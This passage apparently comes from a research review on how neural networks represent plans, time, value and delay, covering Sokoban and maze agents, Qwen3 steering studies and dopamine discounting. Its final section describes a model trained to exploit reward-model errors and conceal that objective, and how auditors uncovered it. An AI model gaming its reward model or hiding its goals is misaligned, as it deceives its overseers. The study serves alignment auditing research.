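Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching. They define search as producing several plans, evaluating where each leads, and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a value attached to each plan, but probes at individual squares showed no sign of separate values for competing routes. Another probe could recover the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. The researchers concluded, with low confidence,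 that the network does not search in this sense.

### How the network settles on a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains much of how the network builds its plan. The researchers found they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

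When the researchers erased what these 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since doing this to a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Editing the channels also gave more control than editing along the probe's direction. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with the probe. The researchers explain that the probe had also picked up channels merely correlated with the plan.

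Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-range channel until the earlier one is finished, then moves to a short-range channel.

Because each channel has a clear meaning, the researchers could work out what the weights between them do. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. To check this, the researchers turned the negative numbers positive when the network was about to drop part of a route. In the long-range channels, this saved the neighbouring part of the route 85.1% of the time.

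When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In one level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that cause this suppression left both routes active. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

The network therefore has a way to choose between plans, which the 2024 study had not found. It is less clear whether the choice depends on how much reward each plan would bring. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a shorter route to the same target earns more. If the strength of a route measured its value, longer routes should be weaker.

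Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two partial routes from a box to a target directly into the activations. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to be complete. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network kept the shorter one. It normally takes short routes because it finishes building them sooner, and the strength of a route doesn't encode its length. The test used a single level and an artificial starting point, but the result fits what the researchers found in the weights.

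They nevertheless compare route strength to a learned value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. They also describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. The comparison to a value function is partly reasonable, since the network distinguishes routes that reach a target from routes that don't. In terms of the earlier formula for choice, the network has a rough version of u, the value of a state, but nothing in the route channels corresponds to w(t), the weight for delay. Instead, delay affects the choice through the order in which routes are completed. A discount factor used in training may therefore not appear inside the network as a number that a probe could find.

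### Comparing lookahead with the training objective

The table sets each network's lookahead beside the outcomes that its training rewarded.

| | Leela | Sokoban network (2024 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lookahead | Move 3 clearly, move 7 faintly | At least 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead |
| Main outcome behind the training | The result of the game | Finishing the level (+10) |
| Smaller rewards | None | +1 for a box on a target, −1 for removing it, −0.1 per step |
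| Discount factor | None on the result | 0.97 per step |
| Latest possible reward | The end of the game | Step 91 to 120, when the episode ends |

In chess, Leela's lookahead covers seven moves at most, much less than the distance to the rewarded outcome. Counting each player's turn as a move, a game often lasts around 80 moves, and a win counts the same whenever it comes. The search program uses the value head's predictions to decide which moves to explore, and the move probabilities are trained to match that search. An outcome 60 moves away can therefore affect what Leela plays through learned judgements about positions, much as stored values did for the agent in the corridor. Leela's lookahead is a poor measure of its goal horizon because it leaves out the outcome that training was built around.

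In Sokoban, the plan extends to about 50 steps, and rewards that far away still mattered in training. Sokoban looks like the opposite case because a discount factor of 0.97 is often said to give a horizon of 1 / (1 − 0.97), or about 33 steps. But that horizon is only the number of undiscounted steps that would add up to the same total as an endless discounted stream. A reward 33 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. At 50 steps it keeps 22%, so the 10 points for finishing a level are still worth about 2.2. The weight falls below 3% only near the 120-step limit.

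The 50-step figure is also less exact than it sounds. The arrows show where each box will go, but only roughly when. A box might need to move only five squares, but if the agent pushes the other boxes first, a probe can correctly predict those five pushes 50 steps in advance. If the agent started with that box, the same arrows would count as a shorter lookahead.

Lookahead can also change while the objective stays the same. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used the same rewards and discount factor to train a smaller DRC, with one layer that runs once per move. They also used a probe to decode a plan from this network, but the probe was less accurate at predicting pushes far in advance. In the larger network, the plan grew longer over the first few steps of a level as the network had more time to compute.

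The follow-up lengthened the network's plans by increasing some of its weights. The original network could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 × 15 squares, but failed on larger ones because the numbers that represent a route became weaker on longer routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 allowed it to solve levels of up to 25 × 25, without further training or a new reward. How far the network could plan depended on its size, its computing time and the strength of a few connections, none of which measures how heavily it weighs distant rewards.

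One experiment on the loops gives more direct evidence about later rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions of the agent that could stand still, for a penalty as low as 0.05 per step compared with 0.1 for moving. An agent that considered only its next reward would never have moved. These agents replaced some of their loops with standing still but went on to solve between 60% and 70% of medium-difficulty levels, so later rewards must have shaped their behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how far ahead those rewards were, because the agent also earns a point for each box it places, and it may be only a few steps from placing the first one.

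## Representations of dates, deadlines and delay

A language model needs some representation of the time between two payments to weigh one due in ten years against one due today. Researchers have looked for representations of calendar time, first of the dates of past events and more recently of deadlines and delays that might affect a choice.

### The dates of past events

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They compiled three sets of dates: the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, from 1000 BC to AD 2000; the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fed each name, title or headline to a model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a probe to predict the date from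 them.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in dates that each probe explained on examples outside its training data.

| Date | 7B model, linear probe | 70B model, linear probe | 70B model, nonlinear probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release of song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headline | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Probes recovered dates more accurately from the larger model's activations, and using a more flexible probe barely improved accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents time along a straight line.

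The researchers also considered whether the timeline might exist only in the probe. A model could have one feature for the 1960s, another for the 1970s and so on, with nothing to put them in order, and a linear probe could still produce a timeline by multiplying each feature by its date and adding up the results. To test this, they left a whole century, decade or year out of the probe's training data and checked where the probe placed items from that period. For each item, the error was the share of other items that the probe placed closer to that item's true date than it placed the item itself, so guessing would score 0.5. For release dates in the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the decade raised the error only from 0.105 to 0.122. The model therefore seems to represent some order among the dates, although features that cover periods other than decades could produce the same result.

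The causal test was much smaller. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

The neuron probably does more than represent dates. When the researchers set it to zero and ran the model on Wikipedia articles, the ten predictions that worsened most were all in passages about music, film or cartoons. Only two of the ten tokens the model had to predict were part of a year, and most of the others were words in titles or names.

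All the dates in this study were in the past, so the probes recovered facts the model had memorised. A model could date every 1970s song correctly without representing anything that might happen next year. The study shows that models have some of what they would need to represent a distant outcome, but it doesn't measure their prediction horizon.

### Curves, circles and the current year

Later work suggests that a straight line is too simple a picture of how networks represent years. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) also learns which functions of the year the activations predict best. One such function might be high for works from the 1970s and low for all others.

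Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 of the same songs, films and books. The activations predicted some of these functions more accurately than the year itself. Together the functions trace a curve that bends through several dimensions. The years lie in order along the curve, and its bends let a linear probe separate one decade from the next, so Gurnee and Tegmark's two explanations can both be partly right. Modell could also influence which release year the model gave for a work by steering it with vectors that follow the curve.

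Other kinds of date repeat, and models tend to arrange them in loops. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a curved line of years in GPT-2 small and a loop of calendar dates in an OpenAI embedding model, where late December is next to early January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles for weekdays and months, and evidence that models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so a model can have an orderly representation of time without being able to calculate with it.

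Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested three models and found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous range of times, so a point between Tuesday and Wednesday may not represent Tuesday evening. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives some support to a continuous picture, because distances along the circle closely match distances between the model's outputs.

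They moved the activations around the circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined 22 different hours with each day of the week. If the circle worked as a clock, the hour should move a day's representation by up to about 26 degrees either way, which is half the average gap between days. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

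The model did represent the hour, but in a different direction. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activations halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Pushing them equally far at right angles to the circle, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. Similarly, if a model represents "one year" and "ten years", a point halfway between them does not necessarily represent five years or anything else.

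To tell whether a date is in the future, a model also needs some idea of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines this through verb tense. The researchers found a small set of directions in the activations that seemed to hold the year. They replaced the values along those directions with values from a prompt about a different year, to see whether the tense would change to match. This did not work with prompts that contained no year. But in early layers it worked over 90% of the time with prompts containing a four-digit number that was not a date. Those layers may represent a number that looks like a year without yet representing the current year.

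### A deadline that changes a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied how time affects choices in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. In one prompt, the model played the head of a household choosing between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It chose the $500,000, but switched to the $20,000 when the researchers added a sentence asking for the greatest benefit within eight months.

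They then patched activations between these two runs. Patching out the deadline did the most damage at the tokens that stated it, while patching it in was most effective at the start of the model's answer. Almost all the switch happened between layers 20 and 24. Attention had its effect mainly at the start of the answer, which suggests that the deadline stayed stored at the tokens that stated it until the model retrieved it to make its choice. The Qwen3 models processed rhymes similarly. Over 71 pairs of prompts, attention in layer 24 had the largest effect of any component.

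This is causal evidence that a representation of calendar time can determine a choice, but the model used deadlines unreliably. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it 960 versions of the investment question, in which the later payment was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time.

| Deadline | Chose the ten-year payment | Gave the same answer when the options swapped places |
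|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |
| None | 96% | 92% |

The last column shows that the model mostly chose whichever option was listed first, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference to this. The figures near 50% therefore reflect the order of the options rather than uncertainty.

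At the end of the user's message, the model's activations were arranged in order of deadline, from seconds to centuries, but did not yet show which option it would choose. Three tokens later, they separated clearly by choice. The model therefore had an ordered representation of the deadline just before it answered, but for deadlines of one to five years, the order of the options still determined its choice.

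Some larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the six-month payment every time in this range. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models use a fixed cutoff, choosing the early payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But that is also the correct rule when the later payment arrives in exactly ten years. It would take questions with other payment dates to tell whether the models use a fixed cutoff or compare the deadline with the payment date.

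Even perfect answers would show only that a model can apply a time limit set by someone else. The condition without a deadline comes closer to testing how the model itself weighs delay, and in that condition the small model nearly always chose the larger, later sum.

### Reading long-term answers and producing them

A probe in the same study distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy at its best layer, 26 of 36, making one mistake on 120 test answers. Its examples came from 300 questions, each with one short-term answer, one long-term answer and no words about time. One question asked what an organisation should focus on, and the answers were "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The probe was also more than 95% accurate on a second set of questions that did mention time.

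This result is weak evidence of what the model prefers. The researchers supplied each answer and recorded the activations at its last token, so the probe classified text that the model had just read, before the model had chosen anything. The probe was also about 80% accurate at the first layer, which suggests that much of the difference between the answers lies in their vocabulary, even without explicit time words. Probes with random labels stayed near 50%, which rules out a fluke but not an effect of vocabulary.

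To test for an effect on choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added the probe's layer-26 direction to the activations at various layers. On 20 new questions, they compared the average log probability per token of the long-term and short-term answers. The difference was 0.17 without steering and 1.39 with the most effective steering, at layer 22. That increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds per token by about 3.4 (e^1.22), but it doesn't show how much more often the model would choose the long-term answer.

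Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before layer 26, where the probe worked best. At a strength of 20, layers 19 to 22 scored between 0.68 and 0.72, and layer 26 scored 0.40. The gap also appeared when the model wrote freely about 13 open questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the results from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At full strength, steering at layer 22 moved the average rating up by 2.2 or down by 4.0, compared with up by 1.0 or down by 0.1 at layer 26.

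The patching results suggest a reason. If the model turns information about time into a choice in large part through attention in layer 24, an intervention at layer 26 comes too late to affect that step. The information would still be easy to read at layer 26 because the residual stream carries it forward.

However, these layers are not used only for preferences about time. Attention in layer 24 was also important when the model only had to classify a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family, as short-term or long-term. A probe on layers 19 to 31 also detected with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error.

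### How much extra a model wants for waiting

Researchers can estimate w(t), the weight that a system gives to an outcome t days away, from its choices between sums of money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices and fitted the hyperbolic form w(t) = 1/(1 + kt). A larger k means less patience, and a reward loses half its value after 1/k days. The small Qwen3 model had a k of 0.0025, which means that a reward lost half its value after 400 days. A human control group had a k of 0.013, or about 77 days.

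The model looked much less patient when the researchers varied the later sum until its answer changed. The median k was 0.018, so a reward lost half its value in about 56 days. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it sometimes refused to wait for any sum on offer. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. The finding that language models are more patient than people therefore depends on the questionnaire, and this model probably has no single stable w(t).

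Steering can still show whether a representation inside the model affects these choices. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried this on Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, with its written reasoning switched off. They started with 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a project, the answers were "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They fed the model each question with each answer and averaged the activations over the answer's tokens. At each layer, they subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. They then multiplied the vector by a strength between −128 and +128 and added it to that layer's activations at the end of the prompt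 and at every token the model wrote.

On 100 new questions of the same kind, the model chose the long-term answer 76.8% of the time without steering. The strongest steering at layer 44 lowered this to 33.7% in one direction and raised it to 93.1% in the other.

The money test was less like the training questions. In each prompt, a user describes an offer of one sum now or another after a delay, and asks which to take. Mráz and Shenk combined eight ratios between the sums, from 1 to 100, with twelve delays, from an hour to ten years, and eight scales, for a total of 768 prompts at each steering strength. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to recommend waiting.

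Suppose the offer is $100 now, and at some delay the model recommends taking it over a later $200 but waiting for $500. The threshold is somewhere between $200 and $500, and the method estimates it as the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(200 × 500), or about $316. The multiplier is then 3.16. When the answers don't switch at a single point, the method uses the share of answers at each ratio that favour taking the money now.

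The table gives the results at layer 40, averaged over the twelve delays with a geometric mean.

| Steering | Average multiplier | Later sum worth as much as $100 now | Answers recommending the later sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short-term (−128) | 8.34 | $834 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | $267 | 54.7% |
| Long-term (+128) | 1.12 | $112 | 80.4% |

With these average thresholds, the model would recommend taking $100 now over $500 later under short-term steering, but would recommend waiting in the other two cases. If the later sum were $200, it would recommend waiting only under long-term steering.

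The effect of steering varied widely with the length of the delay, which the averages don't show. The threshold under short-term steering was about 5 times the threshold under long-term steering at a typical delay, but more than 56 times as high at ten years. Under short-term steering, the model recommended $100 now even over $10,000 in ten years, the largest ratio in the test. Under long-term steering, about $178 in ten years was enough for the model to recommend waiting. If the model were discounting at a constant yearly rate, a threshold of $178 would imply a discount factor of about 0.94 per year, because 178 × 0.94^10 is close to 100. A threshold of at least $10,000 would imply a factor of 0.63 or less.

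The dependence on delay matters because a vector that only made the word "now" more likely should have a similar effect at every delay. Random vectors of the same length also had much less effect. Depending on the layer, the short-term threshold was 0.39 to 1.69 times the long-term one with random vectors, and 4.55 to 14.46 times with the real direction.

In Qwen3-32B, the steering direction worked best as a probe at layer 24 for questions with time words and at layer 32 for questions without them, but steering changed the most answers later, at layer 44. The order was reversed in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the best layers for steering came before the best layer for probing. The most effective layer for steering also depended on the task. When Mráz and Shenk repeated the money test with randomly sampled answers, layer 44 had the smallest effect of the seven layers they tried and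 layer 32 had the largest.

Some of this may come from the methods. Mráz and Shenk built a new direction for each layer, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the direction from layer 26 everywhere. Activations also grow with depth, so a push of fixed size matters less in later layers. In Qwen3-32B, a push of strength 128 is 63% of the normal size of the activations at layer 24, but only 36% at layer 48. According to both studies, the layer with the most accurate probe can be a poor place to change the model's choices, but neither study identifies a single place in a model that determines how much weight the future gets.

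### What the steering may be changing

The long-term answers in these studies differ from the short-term ones in more than their time horizon. One of Mráz and Shenk's questions is what to do first when a system fails. The short-term answer is to contain the damage, and the long-term answer is to redesign the system to prevent the failure from happening again. The long-term answer is also more abstract and more preventive, and a model might choose it for either reason. A vector built from many such pairs could make a model sound strategic regardless of how much weight the model gives to the future.

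The money test partly answers this objection, because a choice between $100 and $500 has no preventive option. But a strategic tone may come with advice to be patient. Mráz and Shenk conclude only that preferences about time are part of what the direction represents. They didn't compare steering with telling the model to think about the long term, which might have a similar effect.

The model is also advising on the user's money and receives nothing whichever option it recommends, so its answer may reflect its prediction of what a financial adviser would say, or its estimate of what would suit the user. The answer could also change because the model's forecast changed, since nothing in the prompt guarantees the later payment. If the model assigned that payment a 50% chance of arriving, the payment would have to be twice as large for the model to recommend waiting, even with no discounting.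 Such doubts would probably grow with the delay, so the large effect at ten years doesn't rule them out. The multiplier therefore combines w(t) with the model's beliefs about what will happen.

Steering also affected how well the model planned. Mráz and Shenk tested it on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a test in which a model writes multi-day itineraries that must meet a list of requirements. Moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks the itineraries passed, while steering towards the short term and the strongest long-term steering both lowered it. They don't know which checks were responsible. These results show that the vector doesn't isolate a preference from the ability to plan. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the money results, since steering moved those thresholds in opposite directions, but a vector that improves planning might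 also make a model better at judging the benefits of waiting.

Both studies used Qwen3 models and share an author, Justin Shenk, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Attention had its largest effect about 60% to 70% of the way through every network. But patching the best attention layer restored around 90% of the original choice in the smallest models and only 20% to 30% in the larger ones, which suggests that larger models spread the computation over more components. Neither study tested steering on a model from another family or on one that reasons at length before it answers.

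## Internal evidence of what a system values

The steering experiments with money changed how long a model would recommend waiting, but its answers reflected both how much it valued the future and what it predicted would happen. A more direct method would be to find a signal inside the network for how much an outcome is worth, then measure how that signal changes as the outcome moves further into the future. Researchers have found targets, estimates of success and traces of hidden objectives inside networks, but the clearest case so far of reading a time range from a value signal comes from the brains of mice.

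### A target in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, so the network had apparently learned two targets that coincided in training.

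About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze, then checked the network's move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The most likely move changed in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

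They then set just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

These channels represent where a target is, and the network acts on that information, but they don't seem to represent how much the target is worth. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector represented how strongly the network is drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the network pursue cheese more often, but adding it had no effect.

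In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it was less likely to go for the cheese when the route there was longer. Discounting delayed rewards would produce this pattern, because a longer route would make the cheese worth less at the moment of choosing.

However, the straight-line distance to the cheese also predicted the choice, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the route. Discounting can't explain that, because straight-line distance doesn't affect how long the walk takes. Removing route length from a statistical model with three distances also lowered its accuracy in predicting the network's choice only slightly, from 82.4% to 81.9%. The network may also be bad at working out long routes, in which case the pattern would reflect a limit on its foresight rather than the weight it gives to delay.

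### Learning from rewards in a prompt

Value estimates in reinforcement learning contain a time range explicitly, because the discount factor is part of the rule for updating them. The Q-learner in the corridor moved each stored number towards the reward it had just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The difference between this sum and the old number is called the temporal-difference error:

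δ = R(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The error is positive when an action turns out better than the stored number implied, and negative when it turns out worse.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B. In each round of a game, the model chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again and received points. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the earlier rounds in its prompt. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a list of candidate features. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learner fitted to the same choices. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse, while removing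 an unrelated feature did not have the same effect.

A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 matched the model's choices better than one with a factor of 0, which considers only the next reward. The researchers chose 0.99 themselves and did not test values in between. The game is also poorly suited to estimating the factor, because the rewards being compared are equally far away. Suppose the best reward is 9 points after the apple and 6 after the orange. At the first choice, a factor of 0.99 gives the apple a value of 8.91 and the orange 5.94, while a factor of 0.5 gives them 4.5 and 3, so both factors favour the apple. The result is evidence that the model took account of a reward one choice later, but it shows little about how steeply the model discounts.

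In a second experiment, the model read about a Q-learning agent moving around a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict the agent's next action. The model again had features that tracked temporal-difference errors, with correlations of at least 0.75, and removing four of them made its predictions worse. But the rewards belonged to the agent in the text. A language model can predict what someone will do by representing what they value, so a value signal inside the model isn't necessarily a sign of its own goals.

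Such signals can also appear without any reward. In a third task, Demircan and colleagues gave the model a sequence of words from a random walk around a network of 15 linked words. The model's features correlated more strongly with a successor representation, which predicts discounted future visits, than with a table of one-step probabilities (0.62 versus 0.49). The features also tracked the errors used to learn the successor representation. Removing the feature that best matched these errors reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9% (the best possible score was 25%). The model therefore uses something like temporal-difference learning to predict what comes next, even when no outcome is better than another.

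### Signals that an answer will succeed

More recent studies have looked for signals of how well a model is doing at its own task. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) define value as the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal. They wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the player has worked out the rule, its chance of success jumps at the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule. They averaged Qwen3-8B's activations after that point, subtracted the average before it, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

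The direction also worked on rules the researchers had not used to build it, and on unrelated tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activations along it were higher when the model was confident in its answer, and dropped just before it changed its approach. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to go back and correct itself, and steering towards low value had the opposite effect. In programming tasks, steering towards high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments.

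Training could change what the model treated as success. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word in a list. The preferred word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. A trained model also wrote fewer comments when asked to use its preferred word in variable names, as if using the word had made it more confident in the program.

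Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable it finds an option. In a further test, they used steering to raise the value of one option in the user's message, and the model did not choose that option more often. A goal horizon depends on the quantity the model compares when choosing between outcomes, and the axis doesn't seem to be that quantity. The researchers also didn't test whether the reading falls when success is further away.

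Reinforcement learning appears to use a similar signal. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models in mazes designed to have no emotional associations, then extracted one vector for rewarded routes and another for punished routes. The punishment vector promoted words about failure and impossibility, and steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively. They argue that the base model already had an estimate of how well it was doing relative to its goals, and that training used this estimate. Such an estimate can rise and fall in the same way whether a goal ends with the maze or years later, so finding one doesn't show how far a model's goals extend.

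### A discount factor that belongs to the probe

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. A probe could do this using less than 1% of the numbers in a layer, and the researchers call this small subset "value neurons". They also identified "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. One peaked when the model found an important step in a solution and dropped when the model made an error.

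The value probe has a discount factor of 0.99999 per token, so a reward at the end of a 16,000-token answer, the longest the researchers allowed, keeps about 85% of its weight. Because the researchers chose this factor before training the probe, it isn't evidence of how steeply the model itself discounts. With a lower factor, they could have trained another probe on the same activations to give lower values early in an answer.

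It is also unclear how much these neurons reveal beyond the difficulty of the question. The researchers measured how often the probe gave a higher score to a question the model would answer correctly than to one it would get wrong, so guessing would yield 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. In the smallest model, question length did better on both sets.

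Interventions had larger effects. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while doing the same to random neurons did no harm. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed little. The model clearly needs these neurons to reason, but a model can lose the ability to solve problems without any change in what it values. Xu and colleagues describe the causal evidence as preliminary, partly because some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

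*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a related method that uses a model's activations to reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning. A small probe takes the activations from a prompt and one response, and predicts the average reward that the model's other responses to the same prompt will get from an automatic checker. This requires estimating how likely the model is to succeed, which is possible whether or not the model would care about anything after the answer.

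### Reading a time range from dopamine neurons

Neuroscientists have managed to measure a discount factor from value signals. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when a reward is better than the animal expected, much like the temporal-difference error. After training, they also respond to a cue that announces a reward. If the cue itself comes as a surprise, the response should be roughly proportional to the discounted value of the reward:

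response ∝ γ^d · r

where r is the size of the reward and d is the delay. An experimenter can keep r fixed, vary d and measure how quickly the response falls.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in mice and found that their discount factors varied. Some neurons responded strongly only to cues for rewards that were close, while others kept more of their response as the delay grew. If a neuron responds half as strongly to a cue for a reward four seconds away as to a cue for the same reward one second away, then its discount factor γ satisfies γ³ = 0.5, so γ is about 0.79 per second.

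This shows that researchers can read a time range from value signals when the experiment varies delay directly. It also suggests that a system need not have a single discount factor. If neurons discount at many different rates, the animal's choices depend on how the rest of the brain combines their signals, so no single neuron determines the animal's goal horizon. An artificial network could work the same way, and a researcher who found one value signal with a short range might miss others with longer ranges.

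None of the language-model studies above estimated a discount factor like this. The value axis would be a natural place to look for one, although its readings seem to follow the model's confidence in its current task. In the Sokoban network, the strength of a route didn't encode its length, so a network can favour quicker rewards without any signal that shrinks with delay.

### Models trained to hide an objective

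Value signals can show that a system is doing well without showing what it is trying to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether researchers could discover an objective deliberately trained into a model. Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human judgements. Reward models make mistakes, and Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit those mistakes.

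They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to avoid revealing why. The model also exploited the other five, and sometimes exploited new ones it read about in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

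Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model. The three that had access to its weights and training data found the objective. One researcher found it in 90 minutes by looking at which features became active on a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors". One of these features led the researcher to the invented documents. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

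The internal evidence helped the teams find what the model had learned, but it did not directly show what the model was trying to do. After training on the documents but before the later training, the model had learned about the mistakes but exploited them about as often as the original Claude did. A feature for the documents could have been active at that stage too. One successful team didn't use internal features. It started the model's answers with a fake private scratchpad, which got the model to mention reward models. The team was about to search the training data for those words when another clue led it to the documents.

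Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including some that were not in its training. This definition doesn't mention time. A model that cares only about the score of its present answer would put chocolate in the recipe, and so might a model that wants reward models to score its successors highly in ten years. Distinguishing them would require a test in which a worse score now leads to better scores later, and none of the researchers' tests of the objective did this. Other researchers could run such a test on the open version of the model released with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

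### Words the model is disposed to say

Another method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. Anthropic's experiment in which a model named French as the language of a Spanish passage comes from this line of work.

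A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here, the inputs are the activations at one layer and position, h_(ℓ,t), and the outputs are the activations at the final layer at the same position or a later one, h_(final,t′). The researchers calculate this table for many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

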